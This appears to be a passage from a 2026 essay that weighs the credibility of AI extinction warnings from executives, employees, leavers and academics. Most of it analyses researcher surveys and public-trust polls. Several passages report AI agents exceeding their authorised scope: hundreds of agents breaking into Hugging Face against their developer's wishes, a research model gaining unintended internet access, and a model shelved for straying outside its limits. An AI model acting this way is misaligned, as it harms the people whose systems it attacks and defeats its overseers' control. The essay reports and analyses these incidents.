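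The costs to Anthropic were probably still real. It paused general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse, and Constantin reports that some launches slipped as a result. Its rivals were not waiting for it. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

The prospectus is also useful because it was written for investors. If talk of extinction were mainly a way to sell shares, we would expect the prospectus to contain plenty of it. But thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and played the danger down. Risks do fill 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. They include "catastrophic or existential risks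 to humanity", according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. But companies have to disclose risks, and long lists help to protect them from lawsuits.

That is some evidence against the advertising theory, at least for investors. It is not much comfort, though, because on thezvi's reading, Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it succeeded in using AI to build better AI. Amodei asks Congress to limit the most extreme form of this, with no humans involved, while his company's business plan depends on getting closer to it.

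### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused training twice after something had gone wrong. Altman said that the Hugging Face attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios. In September a configuration error gave one of OpenAI's research models limited access to the internet, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. This pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During that time, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments and repaired the flaws they found.

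OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release to the public in October. The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Withholding a nearly finished product from paying customers is expensive, and outsiders can see that the model has not been released.

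These acts were costly, but OpenAI had ordinary business reasons for them. A company whose agents break into other people's computers has to worry about lawsuits, and few customers want a program that exceeds its instructions. OpenAI would probably have done much the same even if its leaders thought extinction was impossible. The pauses are good evidence that it had trouble controlling its current models, but weak evidence about larger risks. Still, anyone who dismisses all of OpenAI's warnings as marketing has to explain why it withdrew the product.

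### Leaders who play the danger down

Huang's "0 per cent chance" should face the same test. A chip seller has reason to reassure people whether or not AI is dangerous, so his reassurance has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and he gave up nothing by offering it. He deserves more attention when he says that laboratories that cannot contain their experiments should shut down, because those laboratories are his customers.

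Mark Zuckerberg, who heads Meta, implied in September that the industry did not need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The delay hurt Meta's business, which suggests that the company took those concerns seriously. It does not show that every company would do the same without rules, and Zuckerberg has an obvious interest in people believing that they would. Listeners can learn more from his disclosure of the delay, which went against his business interests, than from his general reassurance.

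### Employees who stay

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, all from companies that build frontier models (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). The signatories asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), but did not ask any company to slow down at once.

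Signing was probably safe for many of them, since an employee takes little risk by agreeing with the boss in public. Amodei signed, and so did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI as a company endorsed the idea in a statement reproduced by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. But 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter, withheld their names, according to a copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. This suggests that some of them expected signing openly to harm them, though others may just have wanted privacy. The letter is good evidence that worry about the pace of AI extends well beyond a few executives, but a list of names can't show what the typical employee thinks.

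Warnings from employees are more informative when they are awkward for the employer. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, as Fortune (2026) reported. (Alignment is the work of making an AI system's aims match what people intend.) Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. His statement is nothing like an advertisement, which would present the product as very powerful and under the company's control. Amodei's essays come fairly close to that, since he writes that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small".

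### What Jacob Coxon gave up

Hubinger was replying to Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. Coxon had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026) notes that others had said such things before, but Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the next day.

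Coxon also gave up his Anthropic shares, because he left after four months and employees must stay for six before they own any, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Investors expected the company to be worth more than $1 trillion. He still had a stake in the industry through his OpenAI shares, though these would presumably lose value if the public believed him. Most earlier leavers had resigned after years of work, when they would probably have kept their shares. Mrinank Sharma, for example, had joined Anthropic in August 2023 and left with a warning that "the world is in peril", according to The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises*.

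Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers sound more sensible in the press than in private, where they admit to being afraid, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). If the warnings were mainly marketing, as the advertising theory holds, these people should sound more afraid in public than in private. Nobody can check those private conversations, but Hubinger and another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, confirmed that people who build AI believe it could cause extinction.

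Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but that he worried about what the pressure to race would do later. His restraint makes him more believable, but it also means that outsiders learned more from him about his colleagues' beliefs than about the danger. Newport, who writes about technology, recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. The engineer was wrong, though he may have been completely sincere.

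People can belong to more than one of the groups in the table. Hinton, for example, left Google and is also an academic.

| Speaker | Knowledge | Interest | Cost of speaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | Unreleased models, incidents and business plans | Large shareholdings; may gain from hype or from rules | Low for words, high for holding back a product |
| Current employees | Unreleased models, mostly in their own area | Salary, shares and loyalty to colleagues | Low if the employer agrees, otherwise a risk to their career |
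| Leavers | The same, but it goes out of date within months | May keep shares; may gain an audience | Salary and sometimes shares |
| Academics | Published research and released models | Grants and reputation; some have ties to companies | Usually low, especially with a permanent post |

METR's six evaluators at Anthropic do not fit any of these rows. They see much of what the company's employees see, but they work for a non-profit and can publish what they find. Their weakness is that Anthropic chose them. A law that let someone else choose the evaluators would make their reports more convincing, whether alarming or reassuring.

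## Do the best-known warners speak for AI researchers as a whole?

Half of the researchers who answered the latest large survey put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent, at 10% or more. The low end of Hinton's 10 to 20% estimate therefore matches their median answer, and the high end is somewhat above it. But when a team in London asked researchers what worried them most about AI, only about 3% named a threat to humanity's existence. The two results are compatible, because someone can give a disaster a 10% chance and still worry more about something else.

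### A median of 5%, then 10%

Most claims about what AI researchers think of extinction risk come from surveys by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. It surveyed 352 researchers in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024, according to its paper *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It invites people who have published in the field's top conferences and journals.

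AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in October 2023, and about 15% of those invited took part. It asked 1,321 of them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no time limit. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Other respondents got a version limited to the next 100 years, or one only about extinction because people could not control AI. All respondents also estimated the chance of "extremely bad" outcomes. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives a median of 5% for three of these four questions and 10% for the other. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

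AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18% from 1,489 answers, and says that roughly a tenth of the people contacted responded. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that a quarter of the answers were 1% or lower and a quarter were 25% or higher, and concludes that the field "can't agree on anything".

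The rise in the median from 5% to 10% in 14 months is weak evidence that worry doubled, because people tend to give round numbers, and a few changed answers near the middle can move the median from one round number to the next. The mean rose by less than two points. The median for "extremely bad" outcomes was 5% in 2016, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and 5% again in 2022, when AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* noted that another team had got 2% with a similar question. There is better evidence that researchers came to care more about safety research. In 2016, 47% wanted the field to give it higher priority, and 68% did in a later survey described in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

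The mean is far above the median because nobody can answer less than zero, while a few people answer 50% or more. Suppose five researchers answer 1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 64%. The median is 5% and the mean is 16.2%, as in the 2023 survey, and the fifth researcher's answer accounts for about four fifths of the mean. Averaging the odds instead (multiplying the five odds together and taking the fifth root) reduces the effect of the extreme answer and gives about 6%. The median is a better guide to what a typical researcher thinks, and a headline that quotes only the mean makes most of the field sound more alarmed than it is.

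### What worries researchers most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London, 2026) reports a survey of researchers' opinions that didn't ask for forecasts. In June and July 2024, the team emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 people included in the analysis were 4.3% of those invited.

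The team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers into about 50 categories by hand. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job losses (7.1%). Existential risk came sixteenth with 3.4%. In a separate question, 87% said the benefits of AI outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater.

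The 3.4% depends partly on how the team defined its categories. Separate categories covered aligning and controlling AI (4.0% of answers), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%), unspecified dangers (1.6%) and people losing their power to act (1.0%). Together with the 3.4%, these come to at most 12%, since one answer could go into several categories. The team combined four kinds of misuse to get its figure of nearly 25%, but it did not do the same for worries about advanced AI. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, accepts in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that 3% "doesn't tell the full story".

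Even so, the rest of that article's title, "Our survey suggests not", goes too far. People whose biggest worry about driving is the traffic still wear a seat belt, and researchers whose biggest worry about AI is something else might still think extinction is a serious possibility. The London survey had no question about that, so it can't be used to estimate how many do.

It is much better evidence about priorities. Mitchell complained in 2023 that Hinton was overlooking people AI was already harming, and most researchers' main concerns are closer to hers than to his. Many researchers also see both large risks and large benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which 40.9% held this view, compared with 21.2% of the public.

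### Is it worth asking for a probability?

O’Donovan and colleagues object to the AI Impacts surveys on several grounds. They say that the project has a focus on existential risk, that it treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and that its questions leave no room for other ways of thinking about harm. A single percentage, they argue, says very little about how uncertain or divided researchers are. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, makes a similar complaint about Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%, which she thinks sounds scientific without having any data behind it. (She also turns his "within the next decade" into "by 2030", which shows how easily a number loses the period it applies to.)

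There is good evidence that people don't hold these estimates firmly. In 2023, the median estimate was 10% for extinction caused by loss of control and 5% for extinction caused by any AI advance. The first can't be more likely than the second, because loss of control is only one way AI might cause extinction. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but naming a specific cause seems to have made the danger easier to imagine.

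Almost anyone can give a probability when asked, and so can a language model. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Each model gave a probability, a range around it and a short explanation. The models were presumably trained on much of what people have written about extinction risk, including earlier surveys, so their 10% is hardly independent confirmation.

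Still, a list of worries leaves out how likely researchers think extinction is, which governments need to know. A 0.01% chance of extinction and a 10% chance would justify very different policies, yet someone who holds either view might give "misuse" as their main worry. The London team is also wrong that probabilities must hide disagreement. The spread from 1% to 25% in the 2024 answers shows more disagreement about extinction than a list of worries could. Repeating the same question every few years can also reveal a change of opinion. But the results measure what researchers believe rather than the danger itself, and the 2022 tournament gives little reason to think that researchers forecast such things well.

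The definition of a disaster matters as much as the format. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 international experts judged in late 2025 that 18 of 24 AI risks each had a more than 10% chance of leading to catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed. A loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, so this is less alarming than it sounds beside a 10% chance with no deadline. The experts judged that five risks would stay above 10% even with some practical precautions, including environmental harm and unemployment as well as weapons and cyberattacks.

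### Who counts, and who answers

AI Impacts invites people with papers at the top venues, while the London team also included social scientists who study AI and people in other sciences who use it as a tool. Someone who applies a standard program to medical scans may know no more about the newest models than an interested reader of the news. Employees of the leading laboratories know the most about unreleased models, but they make up a small part of any large sample. More than three quarters of the London respondents worked at universities or research organisations.

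Most of the people invited to these surveys do not answer, which could easily distort the results. Suppose that 30% of all researchers put extinction risk at 10% or more, and that 15% of that group answer the survey, compared with 7.5% of other researchers. The response rate would be just under 10%, and about 46% of respondents would put the risk at 10% or more. The bias could also go the other way, if worried researchers think surveys are a waste of time. AI Impacts found that most groups answered at similar rates, according to the abstract of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. This is reassuring, but the check can only use known facts about the people who did not answer, such as where they work, and not their views on extinction.

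The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed about 1,000 AI experts and more than 5,000 American adults. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, discussed the results with the podcast host Robert Wiblin in September 2025. Of the public, 56% were highly concerned that AI would lead to job losses, compared with 25% of the experts. Experts were also far more willing to trust AI with important decisions (51%, compared with 13% of the public). Experts were calmer on these questions, so it would be a mistake to assume that everyone who understands AI is frightened of it. However, both groups wanted more regulation, and their answers about jobs are weak evidence of their views on extinction.

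The Forecasting Research Institute has a standing panel of experts and superforecasters whose predictions it can later check. The panel's median expert expects much slower progress than the heads of the AI companies do, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). The experts also disagree widely with each other. The quarter most optimistic about AI's abilities gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040, while the least optimistic quarter gave 30% or less.

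The experts on this panel estimated what share of the panel would later say that the "rapid" scenario for AI progress by 2030 had come closest to the truth. Their average answer was 23%. This is often quoted as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but it is not a probability, because someone who was certain of moderate progress might still expect a few colleagues to pick the rapid scenario. The institute corrected its wording after a reader complained.

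### Field's reading experiment

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) used a small survey to test whether researchers who dismiss extinction risk have never read the arguments for it. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at a leading AI conference, and got 111 responses. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, and most of the AI safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme where Field was working.

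Respondents rated nine statements, read a short passage, and rated the statements again. A computer randomly gave each person one of four texts:

- Stuart Russell's explanation of why a machine with the wrong goal is dangerous
- an older essay by Bill Joy, an influential warning that is mainly about other technologies
- a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher
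- a magazine article about AI misuse that does not mention extinction, for comparison.

People became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to rule out chance, and no text clearly did better than the others. Readers liked Russell's best. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed a small or moderate effect. Still, the result makes it unlikely that a good five-minute explanation is enough to turn most sceptics into believers.

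Before the reading, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate these risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both. Holding both views is reasonable, but a journalist could cite either figure alone to suggest that researchers are on one side.

Field found two clusters of beliefs among respondents. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, and the other saw future AI as an agent with drives of its own. The first group knew less about AI safety. About 63% of all respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that power is useful for almost any goal, or knew only the name. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought that people could always just turn off a misbehaving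 AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. The link could also arise because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, while specialists who have heard all the arguments and found them silly may not bother to learn the vocabulary. It was also weak, since familiarity with instrumental convergence explained only about 5% of the variation in whether people thought the risks overstated. The safety researchers knew rather less than the others about ordinary machine learning methods.

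### LeCun against Hinton and Bengio

Unfamiliarity with the arguments can't explain LeCun's dissent, since he has argued with Hinton and Bengio about AI risk for years. The three shared the Turing Award, so a listener who goes by credentials alone has two laureates on one side and one on the other. Field cites a 2023 post in which LeCun put P(doom) below 1%, while Hinton has put it at 10 to 20%. Each man's estimate is similar to those of some other researchers in the 2024 survey. LeCun's would place him in or near the least worried quarter. Hinton's lies between the middle and the most worried quarter, although his figures have deadlines and the survey question had none.

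*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) sets out the reasoning LeCun gave on the Lex Fridman podcast. He expects AI to improve gradually, which would give engineers time to find and fix problems. If someone builds an AI to manipulate people, he thinks each person's own AI assistant will block it, much as a spam filter blocks unwanted email. He argues that no single company or machine could keep a decisive lead, because new ideas spread quickly through the industry. He also says people have always found countermeasures to new technologies.

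They compare him with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts P(doom) at 99%. Yampolskiy likens permanent control of a superintelligent machine to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that somebody would have to write the most complex software ever made without a single error, and keep it that way for a century or more while it rewrote itself. He adds that people can recover from an ordinary cyberattack but not from extinction.

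Both men think extinction would be unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety work to keep up, and whether people could recover from its worst failures. The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 supports part of each view. Hugging Face survived, as LeCun would expect. But his argument depends on people noticing failures in time to correct them, and OpenAI did not notice this one while it was happening. The attack is also relevant to whether AI assistants could protect people from other AIs, because hundreds of agents worked together against their developer's wishes.

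More researchers agree with LeCun about whether today's methods can produce AI that matches people. He has long said that language models alone will not. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the main American AI society, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas. Only 27% of Field's respondents thought that existing methods could produce it. Hinton and Bengio changed their minds about the pace of AI, but judging by these figures, most researchers had not fully adopted their new view by 2024.

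Bengio does not claim that the field agrees with him. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which he chaired, says that its authors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", about what AI can do, how dangerous it is and how to reduce the danger.

### What the disagreement is about

Koçak and colleagues used three language models to break down the arguments of guests on 493 episodes of the podcast. They found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about extinction risk, paired each optimistic conclusion with the pessimistic ones, and looked for the premises on which the speakers first disagreed. Causal claims made up 40% of these basic disagreements, forecasts 26%, and values 11%. Claims about current facts made up 19%, although they were about 39% of all the premises.

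Pessimists mostly said that a badly aligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for people, or that technology would advance faster than people could oversee it. Optimists mostly replied that nobody has a credible way to build superintelligence soon, or that designed machines lack the drives that evolution gave animals.

Podcast guests are not a random sample of researchers, and many were not researchers. The language models also had to supply premises that speakers had not stated. But the Forecasting Research Institute reached much the same conclusion when it brought concerned and sceptical people together for months. If both studies are right, two experts can accept every published test result and still disagree widely, because they expect different things from the next systems, which have not been tested. Evidence could eventually settle some of this disagreement, but that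 would be harder if the two camps began to treat their opinions as part of who they are, which Koçak and colleagues think could happen.

### Well-known names in September 2026

When Coxon resigned in September 2026, several researchers gave estimates well above the survey medians. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put extinction risk at about 50%, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. SMARTmania reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more and called that absurdly high.

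Irving and Nanda spoke in a series of video interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit that broadly agrees with Coxon. Palisade found interviewees through its own contacts, and it says that they are not representative and that safety teams are over-represented. It had released 12 of the 22 interviews. One interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

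A paper by 22 researchers that September cites tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028, according to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study*. As with the CAIS statement, the names on the paper show only that some prominent people agree with one another.

Other researchers said publicly that they were not convinced. Eric Xing, a professor at Carnegie Mellon with doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that making a virus is like building a Lego model without instructions, where one piece out of place ruins the whole thing. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, said that scientific claims must be open to disproof and that predictions of extinction are not. Xing's objection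 makes one route to extinction look harder. Khlaaf's objection applies less well to smaller predictions that people can check in the meantime.

### Surveys that are already out of date

Nearly all the surveys came before the attack on Hugging Face, including the one that AI Impacts published two months after it.

| Survey | When people answered | Number of experts | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
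| AI Impacts, 2023 | October 2023 | 1,321 | Probability of extinction or similar | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 3,718 | Greatest worry | 3.4% existential risk |
| Pew | 2024 | 1,013 | Concern about job losses | 25% highly concerned |
| Field | Published 2025 | 111 | Should technical researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 77% agree |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | December 2024 | 1,489 | Probability of extinction or similar | Median 10%, mean 18% |
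| *Prioritization of Risks* | Late 2025 | 272 | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, for 24 risks | Above 10% for 18 risks |
| Cybernews | October 2026 | 103 | Could self-improving AI be a major risk to humanity within five years? | 30% very plausible, 33% somewhat |

Experts have also tended to underestimate AI, as they did with the mathematical gold medal of 2025. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, respondents gave machines a 50% chance of beating people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the longest software tasks that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long they take a human expert. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. METR added a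 preview of Anthropic's Mythos to its results while people were still answering, so some respondents may have had newer evidence than others.

Researchers can be wrong about how fast AI advances and still be right about the risk of extinction, which also depends on whether people can keep control of AI. But 42% of Field's respondents agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and that reason not to worry has become weaker.

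Cybernews, a technology news site, polled 103 published AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, after the summer's events. According to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% thought AGI already existed, while 52% thought reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, which apparently describes the same poll, Sandle (2026) reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop it. Yet 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, while 29% expected it to be bad, about a third of them extremely bad.

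Even a random sample of 103 people could be off by almost 10 percentage points either way, and people who choose to answer a poll about AI are not a random sample. Still, the results suggest that many researchers now take the possibility of a runaway AI seriously, as Hinton and Bengio do, without expecting the worst. Nobody has repeated the AI Impacts question with a large sample since the attack, so the median of 10% reflects what researchers thought before any AI agents had broken into a company on their own.

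## Whom does the public believe about AI?

Americans are more than twice as likely to have confidence in scientists as in the leaders of technology companies. This does not necessarily mean that a warning from Hinton persuades more people than the same warning from Amodei, because most surveys measure whether people trust someone to behave well, not whether they believe what that person says. Experiments on persuasion come closer to measuring belief. In one such experiment, on messages about AI, it hardly mattered whether the speaker was a scientist or a news outlet.

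### Scientists and tech leaders

In November 2026, 33% of American adults said they had confidence in tech leaders, the lowest figure for any group Pew Research Center asked about. *Americans' confidence in scientists* (Kikuchi, 2026) reports that in an earlier Pew survey, 77% were at least fairly confident that scientists act in the public's interest. That survey had 5,111 respondents and a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points (Pew Research Center, 2026), so chance can't explain the 44-point gap. Confidence in scientists has fallen from 87% in April 2020 and differs by party, at 90% among Democrats and 65% among Republicans. Even the Republican figure is about twice the one for tech leaders among all adults.

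Americans trust the heads of AI companies no more than they trust tech leaders in general. In September 2026, 45% had no trust at all in the heads of AI companies, 29% had "not so much", 21% had some and 3% had a lot, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The poll had 1,202 respondents, according to Cumhuriyet's *Ankete göre ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığı tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*.

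In the same poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Since 74% distrusted the leaders, at least 47% of Americans must both distrust them and share this concern, which Altman and Amodei have voiced for years. Some of them may have picked up the fear from scientists, films or the news. Others may believe the leaders on this one point, just as you can expect a tobacco executive to behave badly and still believe him if he says that cigarettes cause cancer. The poll doesn't measure how many people are in each group.

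The other polls have the same limitation, since neither measured whether people believe a warning. Pew asked whether scientists act in the public's interest. On 13 November, YouGov asked Americans how trustworthy AI company leaders are in general (*How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders*, 2026).

People also distrust the institutions that might restrain the companies. The Next Web (2026) reports that in a Pew survey from early 2026, 59% of respondents had little or no confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly, but 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. A company leader who asks for regulation therefore represents an industry that most respondents distrust on AI, and is recommending oversight by a government that most of them also distrust.

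Amodei wrote in August 2026 that the public's negative view of AI was "fundamentally a crisis of trust", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026). He thought the causes went back decades and that ordinary people suspect both companies and governments of planning to cheat them. He thought no publicity campaign would change this, though curing cancer might. His explanation is convenient for him because it puts most of the blame on events before he founded Anthropic, but the low figure for government suggests that it is partly right.

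### Ratings of individual executives

In a poll about nine executives, the business channel CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab asked Americans aged 18 to 34 "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" (Wilkins, 2026, *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*). TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI* reports that most of the 1,088 respondents distrusted every one of the nine. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted. Alex Karp of Palantir, a data company that works for the American government, was the least trusted, at 19%. TechSpot reports that 30% trusted Elon Musk.

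The consultancy Veleonis had asked 1,566 registered voters similar questions in May. Its *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) gives net ratings, meaning the percentage of people with a positive view minus the percentage with a negative one. Four executives appear in both sets of published figures.

| Executive | Trusted on AI by people aged 18–34 | Net rating among registered voters |
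|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | 35% | −3 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 31% | −51 |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | 29% | −66 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 24% | −33 |

Amodei warns about AI more than the other three, and he ranks last in one column and second in the other. Someone could cite the first column to argue that warnings reduce public trust in a leader, or the second to argue the opposite.

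The two groups differ in age, but I suspect much of the contradiction comes from how each poll counts people who have never heard of Amodei. The CNBC percentages for trust and distrust add up to about 100, so respondents apparently had no way to say they didn't know. People will probably say no when asked whether they trust a billionaire they haven't heard of. In a net rating, people without an opinion usually count for neither side, which pulls an obscure person's score towards zero.

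An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose two executives get the same ratings from the people who know of them, with 30% liking and trusting each man and 70% disliking and distrusting him. Everyone knows of the first executive, so his net rating is −40 and 30% of the public trusts him. Only half the public knows of the second, so his net rating is 15 minus 35, or −20, which looks much better. But if one in five of the people who don't know of him say they trust him, his trust figure is 15 plus 10, or 25%, which looks worse.

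Both polls agree about Nadella, who runs a company most people have known for decades. In the Veleonis survey, voters viewed Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft positively by an average of 20 points, and viewed Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's X and xAI negatively by 20 to 42 points. When Veleonis asked which of the eight companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly, 59% chose none or were unsure. Google was the most common choice, at 10%. Veleonis advises companies on public opinion, so it has some reason to make their problems look serious. But if Anthropic's warnings had given it a wide reputation for responsibility, more than 10% of voters would presumably have named it.

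What a company does may impress people more than what it says. In May 2026 the consultancy Slingshot Strategies told respondents in its *Focus Poll* (2026) that Anthropic had refused to let the military use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans. Respondents from both parties praised the refusal, and some thought the blacklisting that followed reflected well on Anthropic. They may have been giving the company credit for acting against its own interests, but they may also just dislike being watched, and the question's wording made the refusal hard to object to. Amodei's net rating of −33 dates from the same month.

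### Why AI scientists rate below other scientists

Hinton and Bengio are not company leaders, but they may not get the full benefit of the 77% either, because the public thinks less of AI scientists than of scientists in general. The evidence comes from Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, who used surveys of American adults by the Annenberg Public Policy Center. Respondents rated each kind of scientist on 13 statements, from 1 to 5. The statements cover five factors:

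- credibility: whether the scientists are competent, trustworthy and share the respondent's values
- prudence: whether they avoid unintended consequences, cutting corners and acting superior
- unbiasedness: whether they keep their own biases out of their work
- self-correction: whether they catch mistakes, take responsibility for them and prevent fraud
- benefit: whether their work helps the country and people like the respondent.

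The table shows the average scores for seven of the statements. A higher score is always more favourable, so a low score on unintended consequences means people think the science causes them.

| Statement | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
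| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Unbiased in their area | 2.79 | 3.24 | 3.31 |
| Benefit me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |
| Mistakes caught | 3.22 | 3.37 | 3.22 |

Psychologists use the term source credibility for how far listeners believe a speaker. It depends mainly on whether the speaker seems to know the subject and to be honest about it. AI scientists come fairly close to other scientists on perceived competence, with a gap of 0.26 points, but the gap in trustworthiness is more than twice as large, at 0.59 points.

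The belief that AI science has unintended consequences is a large part of the explanation for AI scientists' poor overall rating, but so are doubts about whether they are honest and whether their work benefits ordinary people. Walter and colleagues attribute the rating to unintended consequences, and AI scientists do get their lowest score there. But scientists in general also score badly on that statement, and the gap between the two groups (0.52) is slightly smaller than the gaps for trustworthiness and for personal benefit (0.54). The gap on unintended consequences is the largest only when AI scientists are compared with climate scientists, and then by 0.01 points.

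This form of distrust might not hurt Hinton much, because people who think AI research has harmful side effects already agree with part of what he says. That view is common. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that in October 2025, 69.5% of American adults expected AI to have harmful unintended outcomes, while 51.7% expected valuable ones. LeCun may find it harder than Hinton to persuade the public, although they share the same prize, because a scientist who reassures people has to overcome their low opinion of the field rather than appeal to it, as one who warns them can. The Annenberg surveys can't test this because they covered AI scientists only as a group.

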